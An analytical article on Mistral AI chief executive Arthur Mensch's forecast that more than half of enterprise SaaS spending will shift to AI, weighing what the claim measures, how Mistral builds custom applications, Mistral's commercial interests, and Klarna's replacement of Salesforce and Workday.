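# Arthur Mensch's forecast that AI will replace more than half of enterprise software

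## What Mensch said in New Delhi

Arthur Mensch is a co-founder and the chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that makes AI models and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. The company says it started in April 2023. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) describes it as Europe's top model developer by reputation. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported its latest fundraising in September 2026.

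On 18 February 2026, in New Delhi, Mensch told the business broadcaster CNBC that more than half of the software that companies now rent would "shift to AI". Software shares had already fallen sharply that year, and news sites in several countries reported the remark. Whether the forecast comes true depends largely on what he was counting and on who ends up selling the AI.

### A purchase request

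Enterprise software means the programs organisations use to run their work, such as accounting, sales, personnel and purchasing systems. Companies used to buy these programs outright and install them. Many now rent them by subscription and use them over the internet, which is called software as a service (SaaS). The price usually depends on the number of users, and each user's paid right to use the product is called a seat. For most of two decades, the seat has been what PYMNTS's *Mistral CEO Bets on Open-Source and Local AI* calls the industry's "deceptively simple economic engine".

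A technician at a bottling plant might need a new pump that costs €4,000. She fills in a form in the purchasing program. The program checks that her department has the money, then passes the request to her manager and, because of the amount, to someone in finance. Once both approve, the program sends the order to the supplier. Some weeks later, it compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and releases the payment.

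A program like this is a workflow application, which moves a task through its steps. Most of the facts it relies on are stored elsewhere. The supplier's bank details, the department's budget and the ledger entry for the €4,000 are in the accounting system, which is the plant's system of record, or authoritative source for these data. If the two programs show different amounts owed to the supplier, the plant uses the accounting system's figure.

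The technician, her manager and the finance clerk each need a seat in the purchasing program. With 300 such users at, say, €40 each a month, the plant pays €144,000 a year, even though many of them don't log in. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren’t killing SaaS*, compares the business to running a gym, where the best customers are often those who pay for memberships they never use.

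AI could change this in two ways. The plant could have an AI model write most of the code for its own purchasing program, a custom application that would read from and write to the same ledger and make the rented program unnecessary. Or it could keep the rented program and have an AI agent use it. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task of several steps by using other software. When the technician types that the pump on line 3 is leaking, the agent finds the part number, picks an approved supplier, fills in the form and later checks the invoice, and people only approve. The plant would still need the rented program, but perhaps with fewer than 300 seats.

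### The interview

CNBC spoke to Mensch at India Accelerates, an event on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit, according to OODA Loop's *More than 50% of enterprise software could switch to AI*. Mensch estimated that "more than half of what's currently being bought by IT in terms of SaaS" was "going to shift to AI", introducing the estimate with "I would say". The published extracts include no calculation to support the figure.

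Mensch's reason was that AI lets people develop software "at the speed of light". ITPro's *AI is making us able to develop software* has the fullest account of what he said next. Working with customers, he said, "in a couple of days, we can create full custom applications" that run a procurement or supply-chain workflow. Five years earlier, he said, the same job could have required "a vertical SaaS", a rented product built for one industry or specialised purpose. The plant's purchase request is similar to his procurement example.

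The claim is about building an application, not maintaining it. After the two days, somebody has to change the approval route when a manager leaves, adjust the tax fields when the law changes, and show an auditor who approved the pump. A subscription pays for much of that work. Mensch does not mention it in his quoted remarks, so a buyer can learn from them how quickly a replacement arrives but little about what it costs by its third year.

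He added the condition that the company must have the "right infrastructure" in place. ITPro explains this as the ability to plug internal data into AI systems. TechRadar's *AI is making us able to develop software* adds clean data, computing capacity, security and skilled staff, though that list is TechRadar's and not a quotation. Even ITPro's narrower condition is hard to meet. If the plant's supplier list has the same firm under three spellings, an application written in two days will have the same duplicate entries.

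Mensch knew how often companies get stuck at this stage. Axios' *"There's a little more friction" as businesses race to adopt AI* (2026) reported that he had said at Davos a month earlier that firms which boast in public of adopting AI quickly often face difficulties in private. Mistral's chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, goes further in Hg's podcast *Marjorie Janiewicz of Mistral AI*, where she backs the much-repeated claim that 95% of AI projects never reach production. That figure deserves some suspicion, because Kahn relays a critique by the analyst Azeem Azhar, who traced it to a study of 52 interviews and thought the success rate among firms that had run pilots might be nearer 25%. Even at that rate, three in four pilots would not succeed. Mensch's figure of a couple of days therefore applies to companies that are ready, and he did not say how many are. This makes the forecast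 hard to disprove, since any shortfall can be blamed on infrastructure.

Mensch made an exception for systems of record, which he said are "not going to change". *Mistral CEO* (2026), a news report from the same day, says he expects the systems that store and structure company data to stay and to become a base for AI applications. dev.ua's *Mistral AI CEO predicts that AI will “kill” over 50%* names accounting and data storage as exceptions. ITPro notes that Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, had recently said much the same.

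Because Mensch excepts systems of record, his forecast requires well over half of the remaining spending to shift. If systems of record account for a share *r* of what companies spend on SaaS, and none of that money moves, then more than 0.5 / (1 − *r*) of the rest must move for the shift to exceed half the total. That is more than 71% of the rest if *r* is 30%, and more than 83% if *r* is 40%. If *r* is 50%, the forecast cannot come true. Mensch gave no figure for *r*, and it would be hard to give one because a single product often combines records and workflow. A customer database is a system of record, but the same subscription may also cover the screens and approval steps that salespeople use all day.

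The venture investor Ed Sim, in CXOTalk's *AI Agents and Systems of Record*, asks whether systems of record will still exist in ten years. In the scenario he describes, agents do the reading and writing, some start writing to a different database behind the scenes, and over time the company ends up with its own system of record. Sim says he doesn't know whether this will happen. If it does, Mensch was too cautious in making an exception for systems of record, and his forecast of "more than half" becomes easier to reach.

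Adler (2026) points out in *Mistral AI Chief Predicts AI Will Replace Half of Enterprise Software Market* that Mensch did not say whether he expected this to take two years or ten, and none of the other accounts quotes a date.

Mensch did give a timeframe for a different forecast. In a CNBC interview of 2 June 2026, published as *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), he suggested that spending on AI might reach about 10% of wages within five years. He put the world's wages at around $50 trillion, which would make AI worth $5 trillion, and added that it all depends on how fast things go. The five-year timeframe doesn't apply to his February remark about software, because a company could spend a tenth of its wage bill on AI without cancelling any software subscriptions.

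### "Shift" and "replaced"

Most readers met the forecast in somebody else's words.

| Account | Verb | Thing counted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensch, as quoted | "going to shift to AI" | what IT now buys as SaaS | none |
| ITPro | "could be supplanted", "replaced" | SaaS solutions; current enterprise software | "ultimately" |
| OODA Loop | "could switch", "could be replaced" | enterprises' current software | none |
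| TechRadar | "could soon switch" | enterprise software | "soon" |
| *Mistral CEO* | "could replace", "could shift" | software companies buy; SaaS spending | "eventually" |
| Adler | "will replace" | software in use in IT departments | none |
| dev.ua | "will 'kill'" | software large enterprises use | none |

Several editors made Mensch sound less sure than he was by writing "could" where he had said "going to". Nearly all of them also made the event more drastic by describing AI replacing products rather than purchases shifting to AI. A vendor whose product is replaced loses the sale, but if purchases shift to AI, customers may well buy it from the same vendor. The quoted sentence gives no basis for "soon" in TechRadar's headline or "eventually" in *Mistral CEO*, which also imply opposite timing.

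There is some excuse for the stronger verb, because elsewhere in the interview Mensch talked about companies dropping old products. He said more than 100 enterprise customers had come to Mistral thinking of "replatforming", his word for moving a company's IT from existing products to systems built around AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty* has the longest quotation, in which he speaks of "maybe getting rid of certain things that they bought 20 years ago". He called this "a big opportunity for us", so he had a commercial interest in it. The example also fits his forecast rather badly, because the forecast was about SaaS and much of what a large company bought in 2006 was software it installed on its own machines.

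### Who sells the AI

In Mensch's own examples, companies make their applications themselves, with help from a firm like Mistral. Kahn doubts that many large companies will. He argues that a manufacturer of widgets does not want to create, run and maintain its own software for accounting, personnel or customer relations, even if AI does most of the programming, because the work still costs too much and ties up engineers it needs elsewhere. This is a good argument about the big central systems, but Mensch exempted most of those, and a purchasing workflow is much smaller to own. Adler's objection applies more directly to Mensch's case: products that handle compliance, audit trails and approvals by several people may be harder to replace than those that only automate a routine. A purchase request involves all of those, so Mensch's example is one of the less easy workflows to replace.

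A company could also skip the programming and buy agents from a new supplier. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had begun offering its Cowork agent with add-ons for particular industries. OpenAI had just launched Frontier, a platform on which large companies can build, run and supervise agents. Kahn thinks this could hurt the established vendors in two ways. Customers may choose Cowork over the vendors' own agents, and if agents reduce the number of employees a task needs, customers will need fewer seats. He does not expect the older products to vanish, since Claude uses them as tools. The bottling plant would still run its purchasing program, but it would pay for fewer people to use it and would also pay Anthropic.

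The remaining possibility is that the plant keeps paying its present vendor, which adds an agent to the purchasing program and charges for it. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) describes four of the largest sellers of enterprise software, Salesforce, Microsoft, ServiceNow and SAP, building agents into their existing suites, where the agents can use the customer's data and increasingly act inside the system of record. Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, told ITPro that the big providers had "an inside track to winning that business", provided they kept innovating.

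Under this arrangement, Mensch's forecast can come true without any customer leaving a vendor or writing a custom application. For example, a hypothetical vendor might have 1,000 customers that each pay €100,000 a year for seats. Some years later, the same customers might each pay €45,000 for seats and €65,000 for the vendor's agents. AI would then have taken 55% of the money that once bought ordinary SaaS, while the vendor's revenue would have risen from €100 million to €110 million. The exception also limits the forecast less, because the ledger can stay in place while the payments for using it move from seats to agents.

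Vendors have started moving away from charging only per user. According to Kahn, Salesforce offers unlimited use of its agents for a fixed sum, ServiceNow charges for some of its agents by consumption or by the value they produce, and Microsoft has added a usage charge to its monthly price per user. Kahn expects this to squeeze growth and margins, because customers who pay for what they use no longer pay for empty seats.

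Mistral itself sells AI this way. In May 2026 Mensch appeared at a customer conference in Madrid with Christian Klein, the chief executive of SAP, whose accounting and purchasing systems serve as the system of record in many large firms. In the transcript, *Arthur Mensch*, he describes agents that handle public tenders and others that match transactions and find discrepancies in the accounts. Customers get these agents through SAP, and the agents work with SAP's systems. He told the audience that SAP was contributing "what no one else can do: deep business context". This is consistent with his exception for systems of record, but less consistent with the view many people took from his February interview, that software vendors are losing ground.

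This reading makes the forecast almost too easy to fulfil. PitchBook cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that 80% of software vendors would have AI embedded in their applications by 2026. If a product with an agent in it counts as having shifted to AI, more than half of enterprise software was already making that shift when Mensch spoke, and his statement was closer to a description than a forecast. A vendor that sells seats and agents at one combined price can also decide how much of the bill to label AI.

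### Half of what

Accounts of the interview differ on what "more than half" measures. ITPro's headline counts products, *Mistral CEO* takes Mensch to mean spending, and Adler and dev.ua count software in use. The share can vary widely depending on the measure.

If the bottling company rents 100 products for €1 million a year, ten large ones might account for €700,000 of that. If it replaces 60 of the small ones with custom applications, it rents 60% fewer products and spends perhaps 20% less on subscriptions. If it instead keeps all 100 but lets agents carry out most of the steps in its purchase requests, orders and invoices, AI takes over more than half of the use, but the subscription bill may not change. The company could also cut its spending without AI or any change in use, by cancelling the half of its seats that nobody uses.

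Spending fits his words best, because he spoke of what is "being bought". "Currently" sets the starting point at the purchases of early 2026, so the total market could keep growing while half of that original sum moved. Read strictly, "by IT" would exclude software that marketing or sales departments buy from their own budgets, though he may not have meant to be so exact in a spoken answer.

The amount a company stops spending on SaaS may differ from the amount it starts spending on AI. If the plant drops its €144,000 purchasing subscription and runs a custom application for €40,000 a year in model use and upkeep, SaaS loses €144,000 but AI gains only €40,000. An analyst who measures the shift by cancelled subscriptions will get a figure more than three times as large as one who measures it by AI companies' sales. If the plant instead buys agents from its present vendor, the AI sales appear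 but no subscription is cancelled.

On 19 February, the day after the interview, Mensch told the summit that AI risked becoming too concentrated in the hands of a few technology giants, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). French Tech Journal's *France’s AI Power Trio Macron, Mensch & LeCun Play the India Summit* reports that he called this a threat to economic sovereignty and democracy.

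## Mistral's custom applications for companies

As evidence for the forecast, Mensch cited his own company's work: purchasing and supply-chain applications built in a couple of days, and 100 or more customers considering replatforming. Whether a couple of days covers all the work depends on how Mistral builds such an application and what the customer still has to do.

### Studio, Forge, Vibe and the engineers

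Mistral launched Studio in October 2025 and Forge in March 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*. Companies use Studio to build, test and run agents and applications, and Forge to train custom models. Training a custom model makes sense for a carmaker with decades of crash data, but would be excessive for a bottling plant that needs software to handle requests for pumps, because an ordinary model can already understand those requests.

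Employees mostly use Vibe, Mistral's agent. *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* (Patience, 2026) describes how Mistral merged its chatbot, Le Chat, with its coding agent under the Vibe name in May 2026. Vibe has one mode for writing software and another for drafting documents, analysing data and running recurring tasks. The second mode connects to Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and similar programs, which customers must keep for the connections to be useful.

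Mistral also sends people to companies, and its *Services* lists strategists who run the project, engineers who build the application, scientists who handle the harder cases, and other engineers who keep the system running.

Mensch explained Mistral's prices in May 2026, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), customers who use Mistral's machines pay by the token, a unit of text a few letters long. For one model, he quoted €1 per million tokens of input and €3 per million tokens of output. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines pay for a licence and for services.

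At those prices, if the plant handles 10,000 purchase requests a year and the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each, the model costs €260 a year. The seats in the rented program cost €144,000. An agent that checks and repeats its work might use ten times as many tokens and still cost less than six seats. Most of the cost of a custom application must therefore come from the platform and people's time.

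### Building the purchasing application

Before anyone writes code, someone has to find out how the plant actually buys things. The official rule may be that every order above €2,000 goes to finance, while the night shift orders urgent parts by phone and does the paperwork on Monday. Mistral's teams begin by choosing a process, agreeing on how to measure success and checking whether the data are ready. This might take a few days of meetings for one process in one plant, but could take months for a group with 20 plants, because the plants would first have to agree on a common procedure.

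The application then needs connectors, which are ready-made links to other programs, to read the department's budget in the ledger and write the order back. Setting them up could take a day if the accounting system is recent and the supplier list is already tidy. It could take longer than the rest of the work combined if the ledger dates from 2006 and nobody remembers what half the fields mean.

Each connection needs access rights. The technician may see her own department's budget but not the payroll, and nobody may approve their own request. An agent makes this harder because it serves many people with different rights, and if it can read the whole ledger, it may show the technician data she isn't allowed to see. Studio offers role-based access control, which attaches permissions to a job rather than to a named person. An administrator can set this up quickly, but deciding who gets which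 role and persuading the security department to agree usually takes longer.

AI has sped up the next step the most. A developer describes the process to a coding agent, which writes it as a Python program. Mistral AI's *What is Mistral Workflows?* explains that Studio generates the input form from that program. For example, a program that takes a part, a price and a department as inputs gets a form with those fields. Employees can also start the process from a conversation in Vibe. For a simple workflow, all this takes hours or a few days. VentureBeat suggests that people outside the technical team could build simple applications in Studio.

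The developer fixes the order of the program's steps in code and calls the model only where the input is messy. A model is good at turning "the pump on line 3 is leaking" into a part number, or at reading an invoice with an unusual layout. Ordinary code checks whether €4,000 exceeds the approval limit, because it gets that right every time.

When the request reaches the manager, the program has to wait. In Studio this takes a single line of code, according to Mistral AI's *Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026), and the program uses no computing power while it waits. Studio records every completed step, so the request can resume from the same point if a server fails while the manager is on holiday, and an auditor can later see who approved the pump.

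Mistral AI says that a company using these tools can go from identifying a process to running it in days, whereas building the supporting software from scratch would take months. That software handles pausing, restarting, logging and linking. The application is quick to make partly because the customer rents much of the software underneath it. The plant would cancel its purchasing subscription and start paying for Studio. Mensch made a similar point in *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, where he said enterprises want a suite of tools that, "when stitched together", lets them build business applications.

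A developer can test the new program in an afternoon by running last year's requests through it and comparing the results with what the staff did. A live trial takes longer because invoices arrive weeks after their orders and the accounts close once a month. A plant that wants to follow some real purchases through to payment, and then see one month-end close correctly, should allow about two months.

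After that, the plant and Mistral share the work of running the application. In the standard arrangement, Mistral hosts the part that keeps track of each request, and the plant's own code runs on machines the plant controls. Larger customers can host both. Mistral released this part of Studio as a public preview in April 2026 and warns that features may still change, though it plans no major changes. The plant pays the full cost of maintaining its application, whereas a vendor of rented software spreads that cost over its customers.

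Mensch's estimate of a "couple of days" is therefore believable for the coding. But that usually produces a working first version, and the plant needs weeks or months more before it can safely cancel the old program.

Mistral AI advertised a job leading the "end-to-end implementation" of a procure-to-pay tool for its own purchases, "from scoping to rollout". Such a tool covers the same path from request to payment as the plant's program. The wording doesn't make clear whether Mistral would buy the tool or build it. In either case, the company expected to need someone to lead the project, even though many of its employees build software with agents.

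### Engineers who no longer write code

Mensch told the deputies that Mistral's engineers no longer write code but describe what they want to agents, which write it for them. He said the work had changed profoundly within six months and the engineers had gone from being craftsmen to managers who give orders. He had been one of those craftsmen himself and said people had enjoyed the craft.

Mensch estimated that €30 a day buys about 10 million tokens, enough in principle for 100,000 lines of code. The finished code is shorter because an agent uses many of its tokens to consider alternatives, run tests and rewrite what failed.

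Mensch also said that the productivity gains from AI shrink as organisations grow. An engineer working alone can go ten or twenty times faster, he said, but the gain is somewhat smaller in a team of five because people have to communicate. A very large company must first remove its organisational bottlenecks. He estimated that productivity across Mistral had doubled in six months, with AI spending equal to 10% of payroll.

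If a little over half of a job becomes 20 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job takes half as long, which explains the gap between the twentyfold and twofold figures. Mistral is a young software company, and Mensch said that it adopts agents easily because so little of its business is physical. At the bottling plant, coding might be a fifth of the project, and data, rights, approvals and testing the rest. Making that fifth 20 times faster would shorten the project by 19%, so a six-month project would still take nearly five months.

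AI may also speed up some of the other steps, such as by finding the duplicate suppliers. It seems less likely to get a finance director and a plant manager to agree on an approval limit.

### CMA CGM and Cisco

Among Mistral's named customers, the French shipping group CMA CGM comes closest to Mensch's supply-chain example. CMA CGM (2025) announced a five-year partnership with Mistral in April 2025, with an investment of €100 million and a dedicated team of Mistral's specialists. Sifted reported that six Mistral employees were already working inside the group, and that the first task in the shipping business was automating customer services such as responding to claims. A year later, Mistral AI's *CMA CGM streamlines global maritime operations with Mistral* (2026) listed help with cargo release, shipping documents and clients' requests for information, along with fact-checking for the group's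 media business.

Mistral has described one cargo-release system in more detail, built for an unnamed customer that is probably CMA CGM. A single release can involve customs declarations, dangerous-goods classifications and safety inspections in several jurisdictions, and a missed step can hold the cargo at the port. The system checks each incoming document against customs rules and looks for anomalies. It pauses where a person has to sign off, then releases the cargo.

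As the two companies describe it, this work adds new tools and does not replace any rented software. CMA CGM's *Innovation and Digitalization* describes agents connected to the internal applications its teams use daily, so those applications remain in use. Mistral AI also mentions MAIA, a new internal assistant for CMA CGM's staff. The cargo system presumably saves the time of people who used to check documents, but Mistral gives no figure for this. The whole group had deployed more than 55 AI projects by May 2026, according to Transport and Logistics ME's *CMA CGM Group Deploys AI Across Shipping and Logistics Operations*, but it also works with Google and others, so that total is a poor measure of Mistral's contribution.

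Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, uses an agent to help its customer-service organisation prepare proposals for renewing contracts. Mistral AI's *AI transformation. In your hands* reports that this work now takes 20% less time. Mistral mentions no product that Cisco dropped as a result, and an employee who prepares proposals faster still needs a licence for whatever program holds the customer's contract.

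Mensch gave the deputies larger figures without naming the customers. He said some customers had earned €50 million because their machines worked better, and some customer service tasks took a fifth of the time they used to. These are customers' own estimates, passed on by their supplier, and they concern labour and machinery rather than spending on software.

Mistral AI's *Customers* lists 42 customer stories, and none of the headlines mentions dropping rented software. They use words like "accelerate", "enhance", "streamline" and "transform" instead. This is weaker evidence against Mensch's forecast than it may seem, because a company halfway through a three-year contract has little reason to announce that it is leaving, and the most advanced projects may be confidential. Patience is also still watching for published results from Mistral's partnerships with Airbus, BMW and the chip-equipment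 maker ASML.

Several companies on the list are software vendors themselves. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* describes an agent for accruals, which are costs that a company records before the invoice arrives. If the pump comes on 29 March and the bill in April, the accountant has to enter €4,000 for March. SAP planned to offer the agent to users of its online accounting system, and then to automate procurement with Mistral's technology. So in purchasing, which Mensch used as his example, Mistral is also helping an established vendor keep its customers.

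### What Mistral gains if people believe it

Mistral's annualised revenue rose from $20 million to over $400 million within a year, The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reported in February 2026, citing the Financial Times. In September the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* reported that it did business with more than 125 global enterprises and operated in 20 countries. Mensch had told the deputies in May that the company was worth €12 billion, so even without the new money its valuation had risen by half in four months.

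Mistral's executives have described its revenue target in two ways. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, which Patience treats as a target for the whole year, up from €200 million in 2025. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said in September that Mistral was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by year-end, meaning the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at that date. This is a lower target, because if the annual rate climbs evenly from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, Mistral takes in only about $700 million (€600 million) over the year.

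Investors in September valued Mistral at about 24 times the recurring revenue it hoped to have by December. At that price, investors were counting on years of growth, which is easier to believe in if half of a very large market is about to switch to AI, as Mensch forecasts. The forecast may also lead IT directors to delay renewing a subscription and ask Mistral for a trial.

The forecast can also help Mistral finance its data centres. Mensch complained to the deputies that the market was forming too slowly because companies did not yet realise how much AI they would use. If Mistral knew well in advance who would buy its tokens, he said, it could borrow money and build data centres sooner. Customers who accept his forecast are more likely to sign the long contracts that lenders want.

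Mistral also has a particular reason to sell applications and engineers' time, since a company that lacks the best models benefits from being good at fitting AI into customers' businesses. The French trade paper Le Monde Informatique, in *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, describes Mistral as clearly behind in the race to build the best models and suggests that it could find its market elsewhere. Mistral has since released a much larger model, which its October 2026 announcement, *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, called competitive with the strongest open-source models, a comparison that leaves out closed models.

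Mistral does not need the old software vendors to fail. It earns revenue whether a customer builds its own application or gets an agent from a vendor such as SAP, and Salesforce's investment arm put money into Mistral's September round.

The same business gives Mensch knowledge that outsiders lack. Mistral AI's job advertisement *Applied AI, Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer* describes engineers who work with clients from before the sale until the system is running. In a second advertisement, *AI Deployment Strategist, AI4Engineering*, the company seeks staff who pass customers' feedback to its product teams. If the bottling company plans to leave its purchasing vendor when the contract ends in 2028, it may ask Mistral for a trial in 2026, two years before the loss appears in the vendor's accounts. Mensch could well have heard of many such plans by February. But in the second advertisement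 the company also asks staff to look for further sales, and people with that task tend to mistake a customer's politeness for interest.

In any case, Mensch's sample is skewed, because a company that is content with its rented software has little reason to call Mistral about replacing it. If 100 out of 10,000 large companies wanted to replatform and all of them went to Mistral, he would hear only from companies that wanted to, even though the other 99% did not.

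The figure of 100 is doubtful. The Decoder reported in the same month that Mistral had "over 100" major enterprise customers altogether. Either nearly all of them were thinking of replacing old systems, or Mensch was giving the size of his customer list and adding what he had heard from some of them. The second seems more likely, and the wording in *Mistral CEO* allows for it, since it qualifies the customers' wish to change their systems with "perhaps". It would be more useful to know how many of the present 125 customers have cancelled a software subscription since February, and what they had been paying for it. Mistral's September announcement mentions no such cancellations, though the company had every reason to include them.

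## Klarna's move away from Salesforce and Workday

According to Mistral, CMA CGM and Cisco added AI to software they already rented. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, instead cancelled Salesforce and Workday, and is now the example people cite most often when they argue that AI can replace enterprise software.

Klarna is a licensed bank that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In 2024 it had about 4,000 employees and worked with half a million merchants. It used Salesforce for customer relationship management (CRM), to keep records of customers and its dealings with them, and Workday for personnel and payroll. Both products are systems of record, the kind of software that Mensch later said would not change.

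### The announcement

On a call with investors in late August 2024, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said "we just shut down Salesforce" and added that Workday would follow within a few weeks. He described the work behind this as "a combination of AI, standardization, and simplification", according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

Some of the coverage mentioned the AI and left out the other two. The Letter Two's *Marc Benioff Questions Klarna’s Decision to Drop Salesforce, Workday for AI* (2024) described a move to "internally built AI and automation". The timing contributed to this, because Klarna was also talking about using AI to shrink its staff. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete*, reported that same month that the company's goal was about 2,000 employees. With both stories in the news, a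 reader could easily assume that a chatbot was replacing both the staff and the software.

Siemiatkowski wrote on X in March 2025 that a recording of the call had leaked to the financial site Seeking Alpha. ITPro reported that he was "tremendously embarrassed" when Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was then asked on stage why Klarna was leaving.

### What took the place of each product

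Siemiatkowski gave a much fuller explanation in Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. Klarna was still "a few weeks" from dropping Workday when he recorded it, so the details were available around the time of the call.

When the interviewer asked where the work people used to do in Salesforce had gone, Siemiatkowski said some of it went to Slack, a messaging program that can also run simple workflows. Salesforce owns Slack, so Klarna remained a large Salesforce customer. He said listeners could laugh at him for moving from one proprietary system to another. Klarna built other workflows into its own systems and ran the rest on other vendors' products.

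Klarna also split up Workday's functions. It moved payroll to Deel, another subscription product, but brought the information about teams and reporting lines in-house.

Klarna confirmed the general picture to Mitchell (2024) in *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI*. Mitchell describes Deel as Klarna's HR platform, which sounds broader than the payroll service Siemiatkowski had mentioned. Klarna would not name the tools it used for CRM, so outsiders can't tell how much of the replacement Klarna built itself.

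| Task | Before | After | Source of the replacement | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple customer workflows | Salesforce | Slack | Bought from Salesforce | None mentioned |
| Other customer workflows | Salesforce | Klarna's own systems and unnamed products | Part built, part bought | Not specified |
| Merchant data | Salesforce, emails, calendars, documents | A common internal store | Built on bought database software | Helped build the tools and interprets the data |
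| Payroll | Workday | Deel | Bought from another vendor | None mentioned |
| Teams and reporting lines | Workday | The internal store | Built on bought database software | Answers employees' questions |

In the clearest case, payroll, one SaaS vendor simply took business from another. But AI did come up when Klarna was deciding whether to keep Workday. Siemiatkowski asked Workday's chief executive to convince him to stay, and complained that the instructions for connecting other programs to Workday were behind a login, so ChatGPT hadn't been trained on them as it had on Slack's public ones. Workday could easily fix that, and he assumed it had since done so. Still, a customer that wants its AI to work with everything may choose between two ordinary vendors for this kind of reason.

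### One store for scattered data

Siemiatkowski called the departure from Salesforce a side effect of a project to bring the company's information together. Bloomberg Law's *Klarna Saved $2 Million After Cutting Ties With Salesforce* (2025) reported that Klarna's data on its merchants was spread across several Salesforce platforms, emails, calendars and online documents.

Suppose a manager wants to know which German shoe shops have contracts ending this quarter and who at Klarna looks after them. The contract dates are in the CRM system, the last meeting is in an employee's calendar, and the personnel system shows that the employee has since moved to another team. An AI model that can read only the CRM system will give the manager the wrong name. If it can read all three, it still has to work out that two slightly different shop names refer to the same shop. In Neo4j's *At Klarna, we’re transforming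 the way we collaborate*, Siemiatkowski said that feeding such fragments to a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, results in "a very confused LLM".

Klarna's solution was a knowledge graph, which stores things as points and the relationships between them as labelled links. The shoe shop would be linked to its contract and to the employee who looks after it, and the employee would be linked to a team. To answer the manager's question, a program starts at the shops and follows the links. If the employee changes teams, Klarna changes one link, and every later answer uses the new one.

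Klarna also relied on a vendor, Neo4j, for the database software in its replacement. Neo4j's chief executive, Emil Eifrem, told Runtime in *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS* that Klarna wanted "a consistent data model" and concluded that only a graph could unify its data. Eifrem has a commercial interest in this claim because Neo4j sells graph databases, and other companies pursue the same aim with other kinds of database.

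Klarna then used language models to build an application around the graph. Employees can ask an assistant called Kiki questions in Slack or on an internal site that resembles Wikipedia. The system searches the graph by meaning as well as by exact words, and a model writes an answer from the results. Kiki handles around 2,000 inquiries a day, according to CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*. That is roughly one a day for every two employees, so many probably go days without using it.

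The model reads records stored outside it. "So no, we did not replace SaaS with an LLM," Siemiatkowski wrote in 2025, adding that storing CRM data in an LLM "would have its limitations". A model asked twice for a merchant's fee may give two different figures, while a database returns the figure somebody entered.

Mensch argued that AI makes new applications cheap to write, but Klarna seems to have moved more because AI works better when a company's data are in one place. Once Klarna had moved the data, it had less reason to pay for the products that used to hold them. This at least partly contradicts Mensch's exception for systems of record. Klarna still needs an authoritative record of its merchants and staff, but it no longer pays Salesforce or Workday to keep it.

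### Benioff's question

In September 2024, Benioff was puzzled about how Klarna was sharing its information and complying with the rules, and asked, "What is his institutional memory?" ITPro's *How is he doing this?* took its title from another of his questions.

Institutional memory is what a company still knows after the people involved have left. If a merchant claims that a salesperson who has since left Klarna promised it a lower fee in 2021, Klarna needs a record of what was agreed and by whom. A bank may also have to show such records to its supervisors. Salesforce routinely stores much of this history for its customers, so a company that leaves has to move its records and keep maintaining them.

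Benioff was still asking in November, when he told the Big Technology Podcast that anyone who declares today's software outdated should "at least tell us what the great new thing is". A Klarna spokesperson replied through Mitchell that the company had "of course" solved the data management problems Benioff raised, and that as a licensed bank it had good processes for personal data. The spokesperson declined to explain how Klarna handled each use.

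That answer deals with privacy better than with memory. Siemiatkowski's account of the knowledge graph is more relevant, because it implies that Salesforce had never held all of Klarna's memory. But Klarna only half answered Benioff's question, since it did not say how much of the old history it had moved or whether its own system logs every change. The question was fair, even though Benioff had an obvious commercial reason to make leaving sound dangerous and was telling customers at the time that they couldn't do this themselves.

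### Two million dollars

In June 2025 Siemiatkowski said that leaving Salesforce had saved Klarna around $2 million. Bloomberg Law's report does not specify whether this was a yearly figure or whether he had subtracted the cost of the new tools. Employing ten engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost the same amount in one year. Klarna was still consolidating the merchant data nine months after the announcement.

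The saving was tiny for a company with revenue of $2.8 billion in 2024. Siemiatkowski estimated that the customer-service assistant Klarna built with OpenAI was worth about $40 million a year, 20 times the saving. The assistant did as much work as 700 full-time contractors, so the $40 million came from lower labour costs rather than from cancelled software subscriptions.

Siemiatkowski said in 2025 that Klarna had discarded about 1,200 software services, and the title of a February 2026 podcast interview with him, 20VC's *Is SaaS Dead*, used the figure 1,500. He called the 1,200 "small software service things". They must have been small, because if each had cost as much as Klarna saved on Salesforce, the total would have been $2.4 billion, most of the company's revenue. He did not say how many Klarna rebuilt, how many it merged into other tools and how many it just stopped using.

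Klarna's staff fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to the filing for its stock-market listing, which Banking Dive reported. In the filing, Klarna attributed the fall to a decision to cut headcount and use AI to run more efficiently. Klarna (2026) announced that its headcount had fallen by 49% in the three years to the end of 2025. A vendor that sold Klarna a seat for every employee would have lost about half of those seats even if Klarna had never cancelled any software. Such losses may matter more to software vendors in general than a customer's decision to write its own CRM system.

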